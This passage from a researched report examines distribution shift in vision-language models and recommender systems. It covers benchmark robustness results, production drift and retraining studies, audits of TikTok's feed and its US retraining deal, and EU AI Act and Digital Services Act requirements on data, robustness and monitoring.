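Visual gain roughly doubled from one generation to the next, and Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half of its accuracy without images. Part of the change could come from newer models declining to answer more often when the image is missing, but accuracy with images also rose. However, Asadi and colleagues found that some newer models described missing images more often than earlier versions did.

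Size alone helped much less. In *VLM-RobustBench*, the Qwen model with 4 billion parameters lost up to 26.3 points on MMBench, and the one with 30 billion lost up to 29.4. Their average relative corruption errors were nearly the same, at 3.9% and 3.5%. The larger InternVL models did somewhat better on average than the smallest one. On MMMU-Pro, the largest Qwen model lost more accuracy than the smallest, but its visual gain was also more than twice as high. As with multimodal recommenders, a small loss may only mean that the model makes little use of images.

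Reasoning raised accuracy but did not make the model more robust to altered images. On MMMU-Pro, the Qwen model with 8 billion parameters scored 35.2% when it answered directly, and the version trained to reason first scored 50.0%. Altered images lowered the reasoning version's score by 3.8 points on average and the direct version's by about half a point, so the reasoning version was still clearly ahead in a typical case. In their worst cases, which average scores don't show, the reasoning version lost 23.1 points and the direct one 9.0, which left them almost level at about 27% and 26%.

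*BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest commercial models in any of these studies, on scientific questions with blurred, faded, cropped and rotated images. On one chemistry set, average accuracy fell from 58.5% to 43.6% for Opus 4.7, from 58.0% to 53.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and from 85.1% to 84.0% for the much older InternVL2.5-8B.

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the models. On a second chemistry set, Opus 4.7 answered none of the questions correctly with the original images, but 13.6% of them correctly with parts of the images cut away. This looks more like a problem with answer format than with vision. Rehman and Shafique repeated the test and got the same result, but did not settle the cause. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much of the weakness remains in them.

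### Training data or image processing?

Better training data can fix these failures only if the data cause them. Saxena and colleagues suspect the image processing instead. Scrambling or warping changes the pattern inside each of the small squares that the image encoder turns into embeddings, while darkening mostly preserves it. This explanation fits the ranking of alterations, but they did not test it, for example by changing the size of the squares while keeping the training data the same. On MMBench, all 11 models did worst with enlarged images. This suggests a shared cause, but that could be gaps in their training data as well as their similar design. The failure on enlarged images is the best candidate for a processing fault, because enlarging a picture without cropping it preserves its information.

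The best evidence that training data matter comes from satellite images. In *RemoteShield*, Min, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained the same starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on different data. They then asked it to locate objects, first in clear images and then with cloud and fog added and the questions reworded.

| Training | Clear images | Altered images and questions | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
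| None added | 54.0% | 49.4% | 8.5% |
| Clean examples only | 56.4% | 46.3% | 18.0% |
| Clean and altered examples | 51.1% | 48.2% | 5.6% |
| RemoteShield | 68.5% | 64.4% | 6.0% |

Training on clean examples alone improved accuracy on clear images but more than doubled the relative loss in accuracy when inputs were altered. Adding altered examples to the training data gave the smallest relative loss, but only because accuracy on clear images fell. The model trained on this mix did slightly worse on altered inputs than the original model.

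RemoteShield's training starts with four versions of each task: the original, one with an altered image, one with an altered question, and one with both. The model answers each version several times. The method picks the best and worst of all these answers, then trains the model to prefer the best over the worst for both the original and the fully altered version. RemoteShield also did well when some letters in the question were replaced by identical-looking Cyrillic ones, a change that was not in its training.

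Other failures start in the language part of the model. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) studied images that an attacker altered to make a model produce a chosen caption. The alteration disturbed the image encoder's output by a similar amount whether or not the attack worked. The language model then strengthened the false signal in some cases and suppressed it in others. These were deliberate attacks, so fog or blur may affect models differently.

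Training data can also explain some correct answers given without an image. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model on chest X-ray questions and answers without the images. On unseen questions from the same collection, it outscored the leading multimodal models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had no image encoder, so it must have learned patterns in the questions and answers. A larger test set would not prevent this if it had the same patterns.

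To tell whether a failure comes from the training data or from image processing, a developer can start by running the same picture through the deployed system at several sizes. If the answers change, the software that resizes images may be at fault, and fixing it could be cheaper than retraining. Training on altered examples is a less conclusive test. It can show that suitable examples help, as when researchers removed sketches from CLIP's training data and then put them back, but a model may also improve because it has learned to compensate for a fault in its image processing.

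## What deployed recommenders show

A company can test its recommender with an *A/B test*, in which it randomly assigns users to the current model or a new one and compares what the two groups do. This can show things that an old log cannot. The company can also watch its data change from hour to hour. Outsiders can do neither, so they rely on what companies publish and on test accounts that imitate users.

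### How production data drift

*ELBO_TDS*, by researchers at the online marketplace Shopee and two universities in Singapore, examines data drift in a shopping platform's search recommender. The model uses 206 features of users and items. Statistical features are running figures such as an item's click-through rate, the share of people shown the item who click on it. Sequential features list a user's recent actions in order, and categorical features are labels such as a product's type.

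All three kinds of features fluctuated. Click rates and similar statistics probably changed most, because the model improved most when the researchers prepared it for changes in those features, and least when they prepared it for changes in categories. The researchers describe most items as stable in the short term because the coefficient of variation of the click rate (its standard deviation divided by its mean), averaged over three days, stayed below 4. That limit is loose, since an item with an average click rate of 2% could have a standard deviation of nearly 8 percentage points and still count as stable.

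More usefully, the researchers found that the daily changes did not accumulate. Suppose a click rate moves up or down by about one percentage point a day. If each day's change builds on the last, the rate will typically be about 10 points from where it started after 100 days. If the rate instead varies by about a point around a fixed average, any two days will typically differ by about 1.4 points, however far apart they are. The researchers compared the distribution of features on different days and concluded that their data followed the second pattern. They attribute this to a stable core of preferences and product qualities that promotions and trends disturb only temporarily.

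The evidence for this is a chart, because the paper's sentence stating the comparison is incomplete. The largest dataset also covers only 40 days, which is too short to reveal seasons or slow changes in taste. If the pattern holds, developers can prepare a model for ordinary fluctuations, because next week's will resemble last week's.

### Robust training on live users

The Shopee method prepares the model by training it on imitations of these fluctuations:

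1. For each user and item, it makes several altered copies of the data. It moves some statistics up or down slightly, hides some past actions and blanks out some categories.
2. The model learns to give all the copies nearly the same embedding, and so to ignore short-lived changes.
3. It must also reconstruct the original features from the embedding, which keeps it from discarding details that distinguish one user from another.
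4. It learns to predict clicks and purchases from the unaltered data.

In an offline test on the following day's data, the method reached an AUC of 0.804 for clicks, compared with 0.798 for ordinary daily updates. Three invariant-learning methods scored between 0.778 and 0.783, worse than no special preparation. The researchers point out that production data change continuously, with no obvious place to divide them into the separate environments that invariant learning needs.

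In a two-week A/B test, the method raised sales value per user by 2.33% and human-rated relevance by 0.2%. When a major promotion began during the test, the ordinary model's accuracy dropped sharply, while the new model's dropped less and recovered sooner. This is the study's most direct evidence that the method helps with a real shift. However, the 2.33% is an average over the promotion and the ordinary days, and *ELBO_TDS* gives no margin of error for it.

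Margins of error are available for Spotify's test of the method by Felekis and colleagues, which penalises song embeddings for revealing who the user is. The test involved millions of users and the model that ranks songs for personalised playlists. The new model had the same capacity as the old one and performed about equally well offline. Over two weeks online, it changed listening as follows.

| Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval |
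|---|---|---|
| Songs streamed | +0.75% | +0.54% to +0.96% |
| Songs skipped | −0.61% | −0.74% to −0.47% |
| Minutes played | +0.50% | +0.27% to +0.73% |

These gains are small but comparable to what Spotify had achieved by rebuilding the same ranking model from scratch. Because the company assigned users at random, the new model almost certainly caused the gains, but it is less clear why. The level offline scores suggest that the new model improved on songs the old system had seldom played, rather than on all songs. The paper does not report a direct check, which would compare the gain on those songs with the gain on songs the old system often played.

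A partly artificial experiment in the same paper isolates the mechanism better. Felekis and colleagues took real users and videos from KuaiRand, a Kuaishou dataset, generated clicks with a formula and added a meaningless video feature. In training, the feature matched the type of user who saw the video, so a model could use it as a shortcut. In the shifted test, they assigned the feature at random.

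| Training | AUC with the shortcut intact | AUC with the shortcut broken |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.725 | 0.691 |
| With the penalty | 0.722 | 0.721 |
| Inverse propensity scoring | 0.708 | 0.708 |

The penalty barely reduced performance on ordinary data and prevented nearly all of the loss. Inverse propensity scoring was just as stable but less accurate because it gave a few examples very large weights, even though the researchers supplied the exact probabilities. Felekis and colleagues concede that Spotify's data almost certainly lack some of the information their proof assumes.

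Company employees helped write both studies, and companies decide which experiments to publish. If a platform tries ten methods and reports the one that worked, readers will overestimate how well such methods usually do. Higher sales also don't show how much accuracy the old model had been losing to shift. To measure that, a platform could randomly assign some users to the current model and others to a week-old version of it, but neither company reports such a test.

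### The cost of a stale model

The nearest published measurement comes from *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which replayed a large record of traffic from ByteDance, the creator of TikTok. The model's accuracy declined quickly when the researchers stopped updating it and recovered sharply with the next update. More than 10% of the embeddings changed within ten minutes of training.

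Large platforms still serve stale models because the models are so big. One group of machines trains the model on new clicks, while another makes the recommendations and needs copies of the updated embeddings. A large recommender can take up 200 terabytes. Copying a tenth of it over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 27 minutes, so the next set of changes is ready long before the previous set has arrived.

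Some platforms send only the embeddings that changed most to the machines that make recommendations. Yu and colleagues instead let those machines do some of the learning, since their processors were never more than about 20% busy. To save memory, the machines store the changes in compressed form. For example, a table with a million items and 64 numbers per item has 64 million entries. If the changes follow only four patterns, the machine can store four numbers per item plus the four patterns, or about 4 million numbers. Yu and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of the possible patterns accounted for over 80% of the variation in the updates.

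The method was 0.04% to 0.24% more accurate than sending partial updates. Yu and colleagues cite industry reports that a drop of 0.1% can cost millions in revenue and that delays of over five minutes measurably reduce engagement. Their experiment measured neither revenue nor engagement. It compared a fast method with a somewhat slower one, so the small gain understates the accuracy lost to staleness, which would be larger for a platform that updates once a day.

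### Fresh or stable?

More frequent updates can also make a model worse. Few shoppers buy overpriced luxury goods on an ordinary day, but heavy discounts can increase sales. A model that learns from the first hours of a promotion will adapt sooner, but it may keep recommending luxury goods after the discounts end. *ELBO_TDS* warns that hourly or daily updates can make a model follow passing patterns and forget long-term preferences.

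Retraining also costs money, so a platform has to decide when it is worthwhile. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, express the cost of retraining in terms of errors:

α = c / (e · N),

where c is the cost of retraining once, e the cost of one error and N the number of predictions in each period. The best schedule minimises α times the number of retrainings plus the sum of the error rates in all periods. Suppose retraining costs $1,000, an error costs 10 cents and the model makes 100,000 predictions a week. Then α is 0.1, and retraining breaks even if it lowers the error rate by 2 percentage points for five weeks.

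Regol and colleagues also proved that the best schedule over T periods has at most T − √(α/L) retrainings, where L is the largest difference in error rate, on any period's data, between models trained one period apart. If L is 0.001 in this example, the limit over ten weeks is 10 − √100 = 0, so the platform should not retrain at all. The platform can't know L in advance but can estimate it roughly from past models. Regol and colleagues' method forecasts the error rates of the current model and of possible new ones, and it had lower total costs than earlier methods on seven classification datasets.

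A common alternative is to retrain when an alarm goes off. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared two kinds of alarm with a fixed schedule in 3,933 simulated runs. One alarm went off when the recent error rate was high, and the other when there was a statistically significant change in errors. Each model could be retrained only 5, 10 or 20 times, and each new version entered service after a delay. The table shows average accuracy after the data began to change, for models that did not learn between retrainings.

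| When the model retrained | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When errors were high | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When errors changed significantly | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule did best when the data changed suddenly or gradually. The first alarm often used up its retrainings on random noise before anything had changed, and the second often missed gradual change. The alarms did better when changes recurred, but the differences were not statistically significant. The limit on retrainings probably explains much of the fixed schedule's advantage, since a false alarm does less harm to a company that can retrain again.

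When models also made a small update after every example, the retraining schedule stopped mattering on the same simulated data. Accuracy was about 77% whether they retrained or not. On loan data, models that never retrained did slightly better than those on a schedule (71.5% against 70.2%), because each full retraining used a small recent sample and lost some of what the model had learned.

These results come from simple linear models that were given the correct answers immediately. A recommender sees clicks at once but may wait days for a purchase or a return, and its catalogue keeps changing, so the advice to schedule retraining may not apply to it. The criticism of alarms probably still applies, because an alarm detects that the data have changed, while the platform needs to know whether a new model would be worth its cost. Regol and colleagues found that drift detectors triggered retraining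 far too often when it was expensive, which is a different fault with the same cause.

### Repeating the audits of TikTok

Researchers outside a platform can audit it with *sock puppets*, automated accounts that behave like users with chosen interests. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tested how long the findings of such audits last. They tried to repeat a 2022 study by Boeker and Urman and a 2024 study by Vombatkere and colleagues, and borrowed some measures from a third. All three earlier studies examined the For You page, TikTok's main feed of recommended videos.

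In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues ran pairs of new accounts. Both accounts in a pair watched up to 250 videos in each of four sessions, but only one showed an interest, for example by watching videos about pets or games for longer. The researchers then compared the hashtags in the two feeds.

| Subject | Earlier audits | 2025 repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of feeds for two accounts that act alike | 35% | about 10% |
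| Signal with the most influence | following a creator | watching a video |
| Watching more than three-quarters of a video | little further effect | strong effect at four times its length |
| Share of the feed that matches an account's interests | 30–50% | about 36% |

Only the last finding clearly held up, and the others are less secure than the table suggests. Elsewhere in the paper, Mosnar and colleagues report 25% to 38% similarity between accounts that act alike, which is hard to reconcile with a fall to 10%. The claim that watching is the strongest signal rests on differences of about 1% to 2% between feeds.

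TikTok may not have recorded the accounts' likes and follows. Mosnar and colleagues requested the data TikTok held on their accounts, as European privacy law allows, and found nearly complete viewing records but, for most accounts, no likes or follows. Data from ordinary users who used only the website had the same gap. The apparent decline of following may therefore reflect a fault in TikTok's website rather than a change in its recommender.

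The mix of videos had also changed since the earlier audits. About one in four was now an advertisement and one in twenty was a live stream. The sports event that the 2022 accounts had followed was long over, so the researchers had to choose new interests for the accounts. TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. It also changed the structure of its web pages several times during the study, which broke the software that controlled the accounts.

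One of the earlier studies had published incomplete code, and the other's link was broken. Some accounts in those studies had also watched the videos they were meant to like for less time than the other videos. The repeat took about nine person-months, and its results still depended on how similarity was measured. The difference between feeds in different countries shrank considerably when Mosnar and colleagues counted any two videos that shared a hashtag as similar.

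Some tests gave the same conclusions when repeated within a short period, so chance probably does not explain everything that changed. But the platform, its videos and the audit method had all changed, so the comparison cannot show what happened to the recommender. This matters to regulators because European law now requires independent audits of large platforms. A 2022 finding may be a poor guide to the system in use today, and a different result now may not prove that the company changed anything.

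### Feeds that change within days

An audit's timing affects its result even when the method stays the same. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) followed accounts with US internet addresses for up to 16 days. In September 2025, one group of 32 accounts began by watching videos on a single divisive topic. They then watched cooking videos and any videos that matched their view of that topic, and skipped the rest.

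For accounts interested in US politics, political videos soon made up 60% to 80% of the feed and stayed there. Accounts interested in the flat-earth theory were shown more and more videos about it at first, but after about five days cooking videos took over. Accounts interested in vaccines were shown 126 videos on the subject in total, and those interested in climate change were shown six. An audit would have found a growing number of flat-earth videos if it had stopped on the fourth day, but mostly cooking videos if it had covered only the second week.

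The accounts followed the same rule throughout, but what they watched depended on what TikTok offered them, so early recommendations shaped later ones. The experiment cannot show whether TikTok deliberately holds back certain topics, because cooking is popular and there may have been few suitable videos about the climate.

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a user's actions from the effects of other changes on the platform. They copied one account's viewing history to several new accounts by imitating the data that the mobile app sends to TikTok. They then had the new accounts behave differently over the same period, so that news events and software updates affected them all alike.

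Each run had three phases of 200 videos. The original account watched everything on one topic: cooking, fitness or sports betting. The copies then rejected the topic, either by skipping its videos or by marking them "Not Interested". Both methods reduced the number of videos on the topic, and marking them usually worked better. In the last phase, some copies started watching the topic again, and it came to dominate many of their feeds again. This happened more often with cooking and fitness than with betting. Kaplan and colleagues thus avoid the main weakness of the repeated audits, but copies that run side by side cannot show how the recommender has changed over several years.

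### A law that changed the training data

In the United States, concern about foreign influence led TikTok to promise to train its recommender on different data. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act of 2024 required ByteDance to sell TikTok's US operations or see the app banned. Duffy (2026) explains in *A spin-off deal saved TikTok's US future* that lawmakers feared China could take Americans' data or manipulate what they saw. The act therefore also prohibited ByteDance and the new owners from cooperating to run the recommendation algorithm.

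President Trump delayed enforcement several times and approved a deal in September 2025. A White House fact sheet, quoted in LifeSiteNews' *Trump admin touts new TikTok accounts despite China election meddling allegations* (2026), required all recommendation models that use US user data to be retrained. On January 22, 2026, the new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, announced it would retrain, test and update the algorithm on US user data. The software company Oracle would host the algorithm and review its code, according to Nkhwashu's *TikTok launches new entity to avert US ban* (2026).

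ByteDance kept 19.9% of the joint venture, and the investors Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX each took 15%. ByteDance also kept the rights to the algorithm and licenses it to the joint venture. Duffy reports that Chinese officials had earlier suggested such a licence could help win Beijing's approval. The arrangement is hard to reconcile with the ban on cooperation, but President Trump declared that the deal satisfied the act.

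If the joint venture retrains ByteDance's existing model, some of what that model learned elsewhere may remain. If it trains a new model on US data alone, those learned preferences disappear, but the design and the training goal still come from ByteDance. In either case, new data would not remove a rule that programmers wrote separately, such as a filter that hides certain videos. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users*, add that the licence might forbid the new owners from removing such controls. They call for the company to publish the licence terms.

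### What is known about the retraining

Four months after the deal, the company had released few details. Markey (2026), a Democratic senator who had opposed the act, wrote to the joint venture on May 29 to ask which models it would retrain, on what kinds of data and by when. He also asked whether ByteDance would still design or train any of the models, and whether it would receive user data or information about the models. He requested answers by June 18.

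Markey doubted that inspecting the code could make up for the missing details. The letter cites a 2024 court statement in which a Justice Department official said that TikTok's algorithms contained about two billion lines of code and that, by Oracle's estimate, a full review would take three years. The official added that a review could not show whether a feature's purpose was commercial or malicious. Much of a recommender's behaviour also depends on learned numbers that are not in the code, so a reviewer would need to test the trained model as well.

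Accounts differ on who controls the system. According to the White House fact sheet, the joint venture controls the operation of the algorithm. Sifaoui (2026), in *The TikTok saga*, argues that Oracle can examine the algorithm but cannot change it alone or block updates from ByteDance. The public cannot settle the question without the text of the licence.

Later news concerned the company more than its models. LifeSiteNews reports that in July 2026 the Justice Department told federal employees they could install TikTok on government devices again, on the grounds that the app had changed owners. That decision does not show whether anyone had retrained the algorithm. In October, Politico found that US staff still worked regularly with ByteDance colleagues abroad on new features and moderation, according to menow.fr's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* (2026). The investigation offered no proof that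 Chinese authorities controlled the recommendations.

### Why complaints do not measure the effect

Soon after the deal, users accused TikTok of limiting the reach of videos about immigration raids, the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. MacCarthy and Schonander cite these accusations as a reason to give independent researchers access. The accusations are weak evidence about the retraining, because the joint venture had also taken over moderation decisions, which can reduce a video's reach without any change to the recommender. People who had just heard about the new owners were also more likely to notice and complain when a video did badly.

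The timing is uncertain too. Digiday noted in January, in *TikTok's confirmed U.S. deal still leaves unanswered questions*, that nobody outside the company knew when the separation would happen or whether it already had. Masnick, Bode and colleagues (2026) point out in *tiktok ban*, a collection of Techdirt blog posts, that users also had no new app to install. Complaints from January may therefore describe the old model. An outage would also be weak evidence of a new model, because moving to new servers can cause one even if the recommender stays the same.

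The audits described above do not fill the gap. Mosnar and colleagues finished their audit almost a year before the deal. Pecher and colleagues ran accounts in both September 2025 and January 2026, but each September account watched political videos from one side, while the January accounts, of which there were only four, watched videos from both. Any difference between the two groups could therefore come from their viewing habits.

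The September accounts could still serve as a baseline. Pecher and colleagues offer their data to other researchers on request, so someone could run new accounts with the same rules and compare the results. A comparison country would help separate the deal's effect from general changes on TikTok. Suppose the share of American-made videos rose from 60% to 75% in the United States, and from 40% to 48% in Canada, where the joint venture does not run the app. The US increase of 15 points would exceed the Canadian increase of 8 points by 7 points, which would be a rough estimate of the deal's effect.

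Even this would mix the effects of the retraining with those of the new moderation and any other change the owners made in the United States. To isolate the retraining, the joint venture could keep the old model running for a small random group of users for a few weeks, as Spotify did when it tested its new ranking model. If it has already switched everyone over, it could at least publish the date of the switch, so researchers with recordings from before and after could look for a sudden change.

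## What laws and standards require of the data

The TikTok deal set terms for a single company. The European Union has the most detailed general rules on the data behind recommenders and image-text models. Its AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems mainly by their purpose, and its Digital Services Act of 2022 regulates online platforms, including their recommenders. Several of the EU provisions described here require something close to protection against distribution shift, although none uses that term.

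### Which systems are high-risk

The AI Act's main rules on data apply only to *high-risk* systems. A system can fall into this class either because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, a toy or a lift, or because it has one of the purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring and influencing elections.

Neither route applies to most feeds. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude general recommenders that carry political content among other things, even if they influence political opinions in practice, because their providers do not intend that influence. The table lists this case with examples from two of the Commission's web pages, *Employment* and *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

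| What the system does | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Targets job advertisements at particular social media users | yes | affects who learns of a vacancy |
| Ranks self-employed workers for a platform's customers | yes | affects access to work |
| Suggests vacancies to jobseekers through an employment agency | yes | affects which jobs people see |
| Suggests vacancies to a jobseeker who runs the tool alone | no | outside the employer's control |
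| Targets political advertisements | yes | intended to influence votes |
| Fills a general feed that includes political content | no | any influence on votes is unintended |

Two job recommenders trained on the same log can therefore be subject to very different legal duties. A company cannot avoid these duties by splitting a system into parts. If one component gathers candidates and another ranks them, the European Commission would treat the two as one system when they serve a high-risk purpose together. The Act exempts some systems with minor roles, such as narrow procedural tasks, but not if they profile people, as most personalised recommenders do.

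Annex III includes some uses of models that process images, such as emotion recognition and some uses of facial recognition. A vision-language model that helps diagnose disease could be high-risk as a medical device, while one that finds shoes similar to those in a photograph normally would not be high-risk. Amendments in 2026 also narrowed the definition of a safety component. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a component that only assists users or improves performance no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

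These classifications could still change, since the guidelines are a draft and will not be binding. The compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

### Article 10: data that suit the setting

Article 10 governs the data themselves, mainly during development. The European Commission's online text of *Article 10* requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The standard depends on the system's purpose. The data must also reflect the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the provider intends people to use the system. A company that trained a job-advertising recommender on German logs and sold it in Portugal would have to consider whether Portuguese jobseekers behave differently.

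That paragraph comes closest to naming distribution shift, because it requires the training data to match the data in use. It does not mention time, though a lawyer could argue that a log from 2019 no longer represents the jobseekers of 2027, or that "contextual" includes the time period. The Article also lists updating among the data-preparation steps that providers must manage, but it sets no maximum age for data and no schedule for updates.

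Providers must also record where the data came from, identify gaps, and state their assumptions about what the data measure. For a recommender, one assumption might be that a person who did not click on an advertisement was not interested, which is wrong if the person never saw it.

The Act does not define "representative", which can mean at least two things. It can mean that a dataset has the same proportions as the population, or that it contains enough examples of every group for a model to learn from. Suppose 1% of jobseekers use a screen reader, and a company collects 10,000 records at random. About 100 will come from screen-reader users, which matches the population but may be too few for training. If the company adds 900 more such records, the group makes up about 9% of the data. The model then has more examples of the group to learn from, but its average score on those data no longer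 reflects how well it works for jobseekers overall.

Article 10 may allow both meanings of "representative". It requires "appropriate statistical properties" for the groups concerned and lets providers meet the standard with a combination of datasets. A company could train on the enlarged set, test on the proportionate one, and report results for screen-reader users separately. Under either meaning, representative inputs do not protect against concept shift, in which the right answer to the same input changes.

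The Article also requires providers to look for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Checking for bias can require sensitive information such as ethnicity, which privacy law restricts. Providers of high-risk systems were already permitted to use such data for this purpose, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, extended that permission to other systems. A video platform, for example, could use data on ethnicity to test whether its recommendations are worse for one ethnic group, provided that less sensitive data would not be enough. Orrick notes that the amendment does not require anyone to run such a test.

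### Article 15: consistent performance

*Article 15*, in the European Commission's text, requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust to an appropriate level and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's level of accuracy and the measure they used. The Article does not specify a test, although the choice can change the result. SASRec's score on one film dataset, for example, was twice as high with one data split as with another. The Article does require the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness.

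The Act does not clearly define "robustness" either, as the appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out. The fourth paragraph requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The fifth covers attacks, such as planting false training data or designing inputs to cause mistakes. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret both paragraphs as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance.

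On that reading, a sudden shift that lowers accuracy should count. A slow change in what jobseekers want is harder to classify, because nobody has made an error and nothing is faulty. The requirement of consistent performance fits better, since it applies whatever the cause of the decline.

The Article does not make clear whether consistency refers to the average score, the score for each group or the recommendations themselves. The average score can rise while the model gets worse for most of its users, as in the two-group example at the start. A retrained model can also keep the same accuracy but recommend different items.

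If a system continues to learn after release, Article 15 requires its developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence future inputs. This duty concerns bias, so it may not apply if a loop only concentrates demand on a few products. It is also unclear whether a system "continues to learn" when its provider replaces the model every week with one trained on the latest log. Article 10's check for bias applies in either case.

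### Article 72: monitoring after release

*Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that they can tell whether it still complies with the Act, including Articles 10 and 15. The data may come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources. *Recital 155*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes this monitoring as key to handling the risks of systems that keep learning.

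The Article does not specify what to measure, how often to measure it or how large a loss requires action. Each provider must set out its approach in a monitoring plan. The Commission must publish guidance and a template by September 2, 2027, three months before the duties begin for companies with high-risk recommenders.

### Article 53: a summary of the training content

A separate part of the Act covers *general-purpose models*, which can perform many different tasks. Commission guidelines from 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Large vision-language models usually meet this test. CLIP and recommenders that generate product codes probably do not, because they generate none of these outputs.

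*Article 53*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. They must also keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation up to date and give it to the authorities on request. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless their models pose systemic risks, but they must still publish the summary.

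The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary is partly a tool for copyright holders. The summary's template requires a list of the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Such a list could show that a model relied heavily on stock photographs, but not how many drawings or photographs of poorer homes the data contained. Article 53 does not require the data to be representative or recent.

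### When the duties begin

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. The high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for systems built into products, but the Digital Omnibus postponed both dates:

- **December 2, 2027** for stand-alone systems with a purpose listed in Annex III, such as targeted job advertising.
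- **August 2, 2028** for systems built into products that EU safety law covers, such as medical devices.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). For systems meant for public authorities, Orrick gives a final deadline of August 2, 2030, whether or not they change. A company that launches a recommender for job advertisements in November 2027 might retrain it every night for years and could argue that new data leave the design unchanged. If authorities accept that argument, the system could remain exempt from Articles 10, 15 and 72 even after every parameter in the model has changed.

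### Standards for data quality

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. If a provider follows a *harmonised standard*, meaning one the EU has officially recognised, authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirement. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards in 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026, they had published one standard, on how providers should manage quality within their organisations.

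The standards that would cover data in most detail were still in development. One draft, prEN 18284, covers the quality and governance of datasets, and others cover bias, accuracy and robustness. Until they are ready, each provider has to decide for itself what "sufficiently representative" requires. The new dates for high-risk systems are fixed, so further delays to the standards will not automatically postpone those dates.

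The international series ISO/IEC 5259 is already available, but it is voluntary and does not carry the same legal presumption. Its second part, published in 2024, lists measurable properties of data, including representativeness, diversity, balance and currentness, which is whether the data are the right age for their use. Article 10 does not treat age as a separate property. The series describes quality management as a process that continues over the life of a dataset. Organisations choose their own thresholds, so two companies can both follow the standard and accept data of very different ages.

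### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act covers general feeds, but the AI Act's high-risk rules do not. Most of the Digital Services Act's duties for recommenders apply only to *very large online platforms*, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The duty to explain rankings also applies to smaller platforms, except those run by small businesses.

| Article | Duty | What it governs | When it applies |
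|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main parameters that determine recommendations | disclosure about the model | continuously |
| 34 | Assess systemic risks, such as harm to elections, minors or mental health | outcomes | yearly, and before major new features |
| 35 | Reduce those risks | model and outcomes | continuously |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit | compliance with the other duties | yearly |
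| 38 | Offer a version of each recommender without profiling | data used for each recommendation | continuously |
| 40 | Give approved researchers access to data | evidence about outcomes | on request |

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to list the most significant criteria its recommender uses, such as viewing time, and the reasons for their relative importance, but not to describe the training data. The risk assessment comes closer to covering data, since platforms must consider how their recommenders and their "data related practices" affect each risk. Article 35 lists testing and adapting recommenders as one way to reduce risks. None of these duties sets a required level of accuracy.

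A feed without profiling might show everyone in a country the same popular videos. This would limit the personal data behind each recommendation, but the platform would still use its log to find out which videos are popular. So the feed would remain exposed to popularity shift and feedback loops.

Article 40 could give researchers evidence that automated accounts cannot provide. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request internal data for studies of systemic risk. A dated record of what real users saw would help them distinguish a change in the recommender from a change in the available videos. Platforms can ask the regulator to amend a request if it would expose trade secrets or create a security risk.

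### Enforcement against recommenders

The Commission has used these powers mostly against TikTok and Meta. In December 2024, it opened proceedings over the Romanian presidential election, in part to examine the risk that coordinated accounts had manipulated TikTok's recommender. *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections*, an open textbook, includes the announcement. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

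In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and called for changes, including to its recommender. In July, it found that Instagram and Facebook violated the law through addictive features such as personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026).

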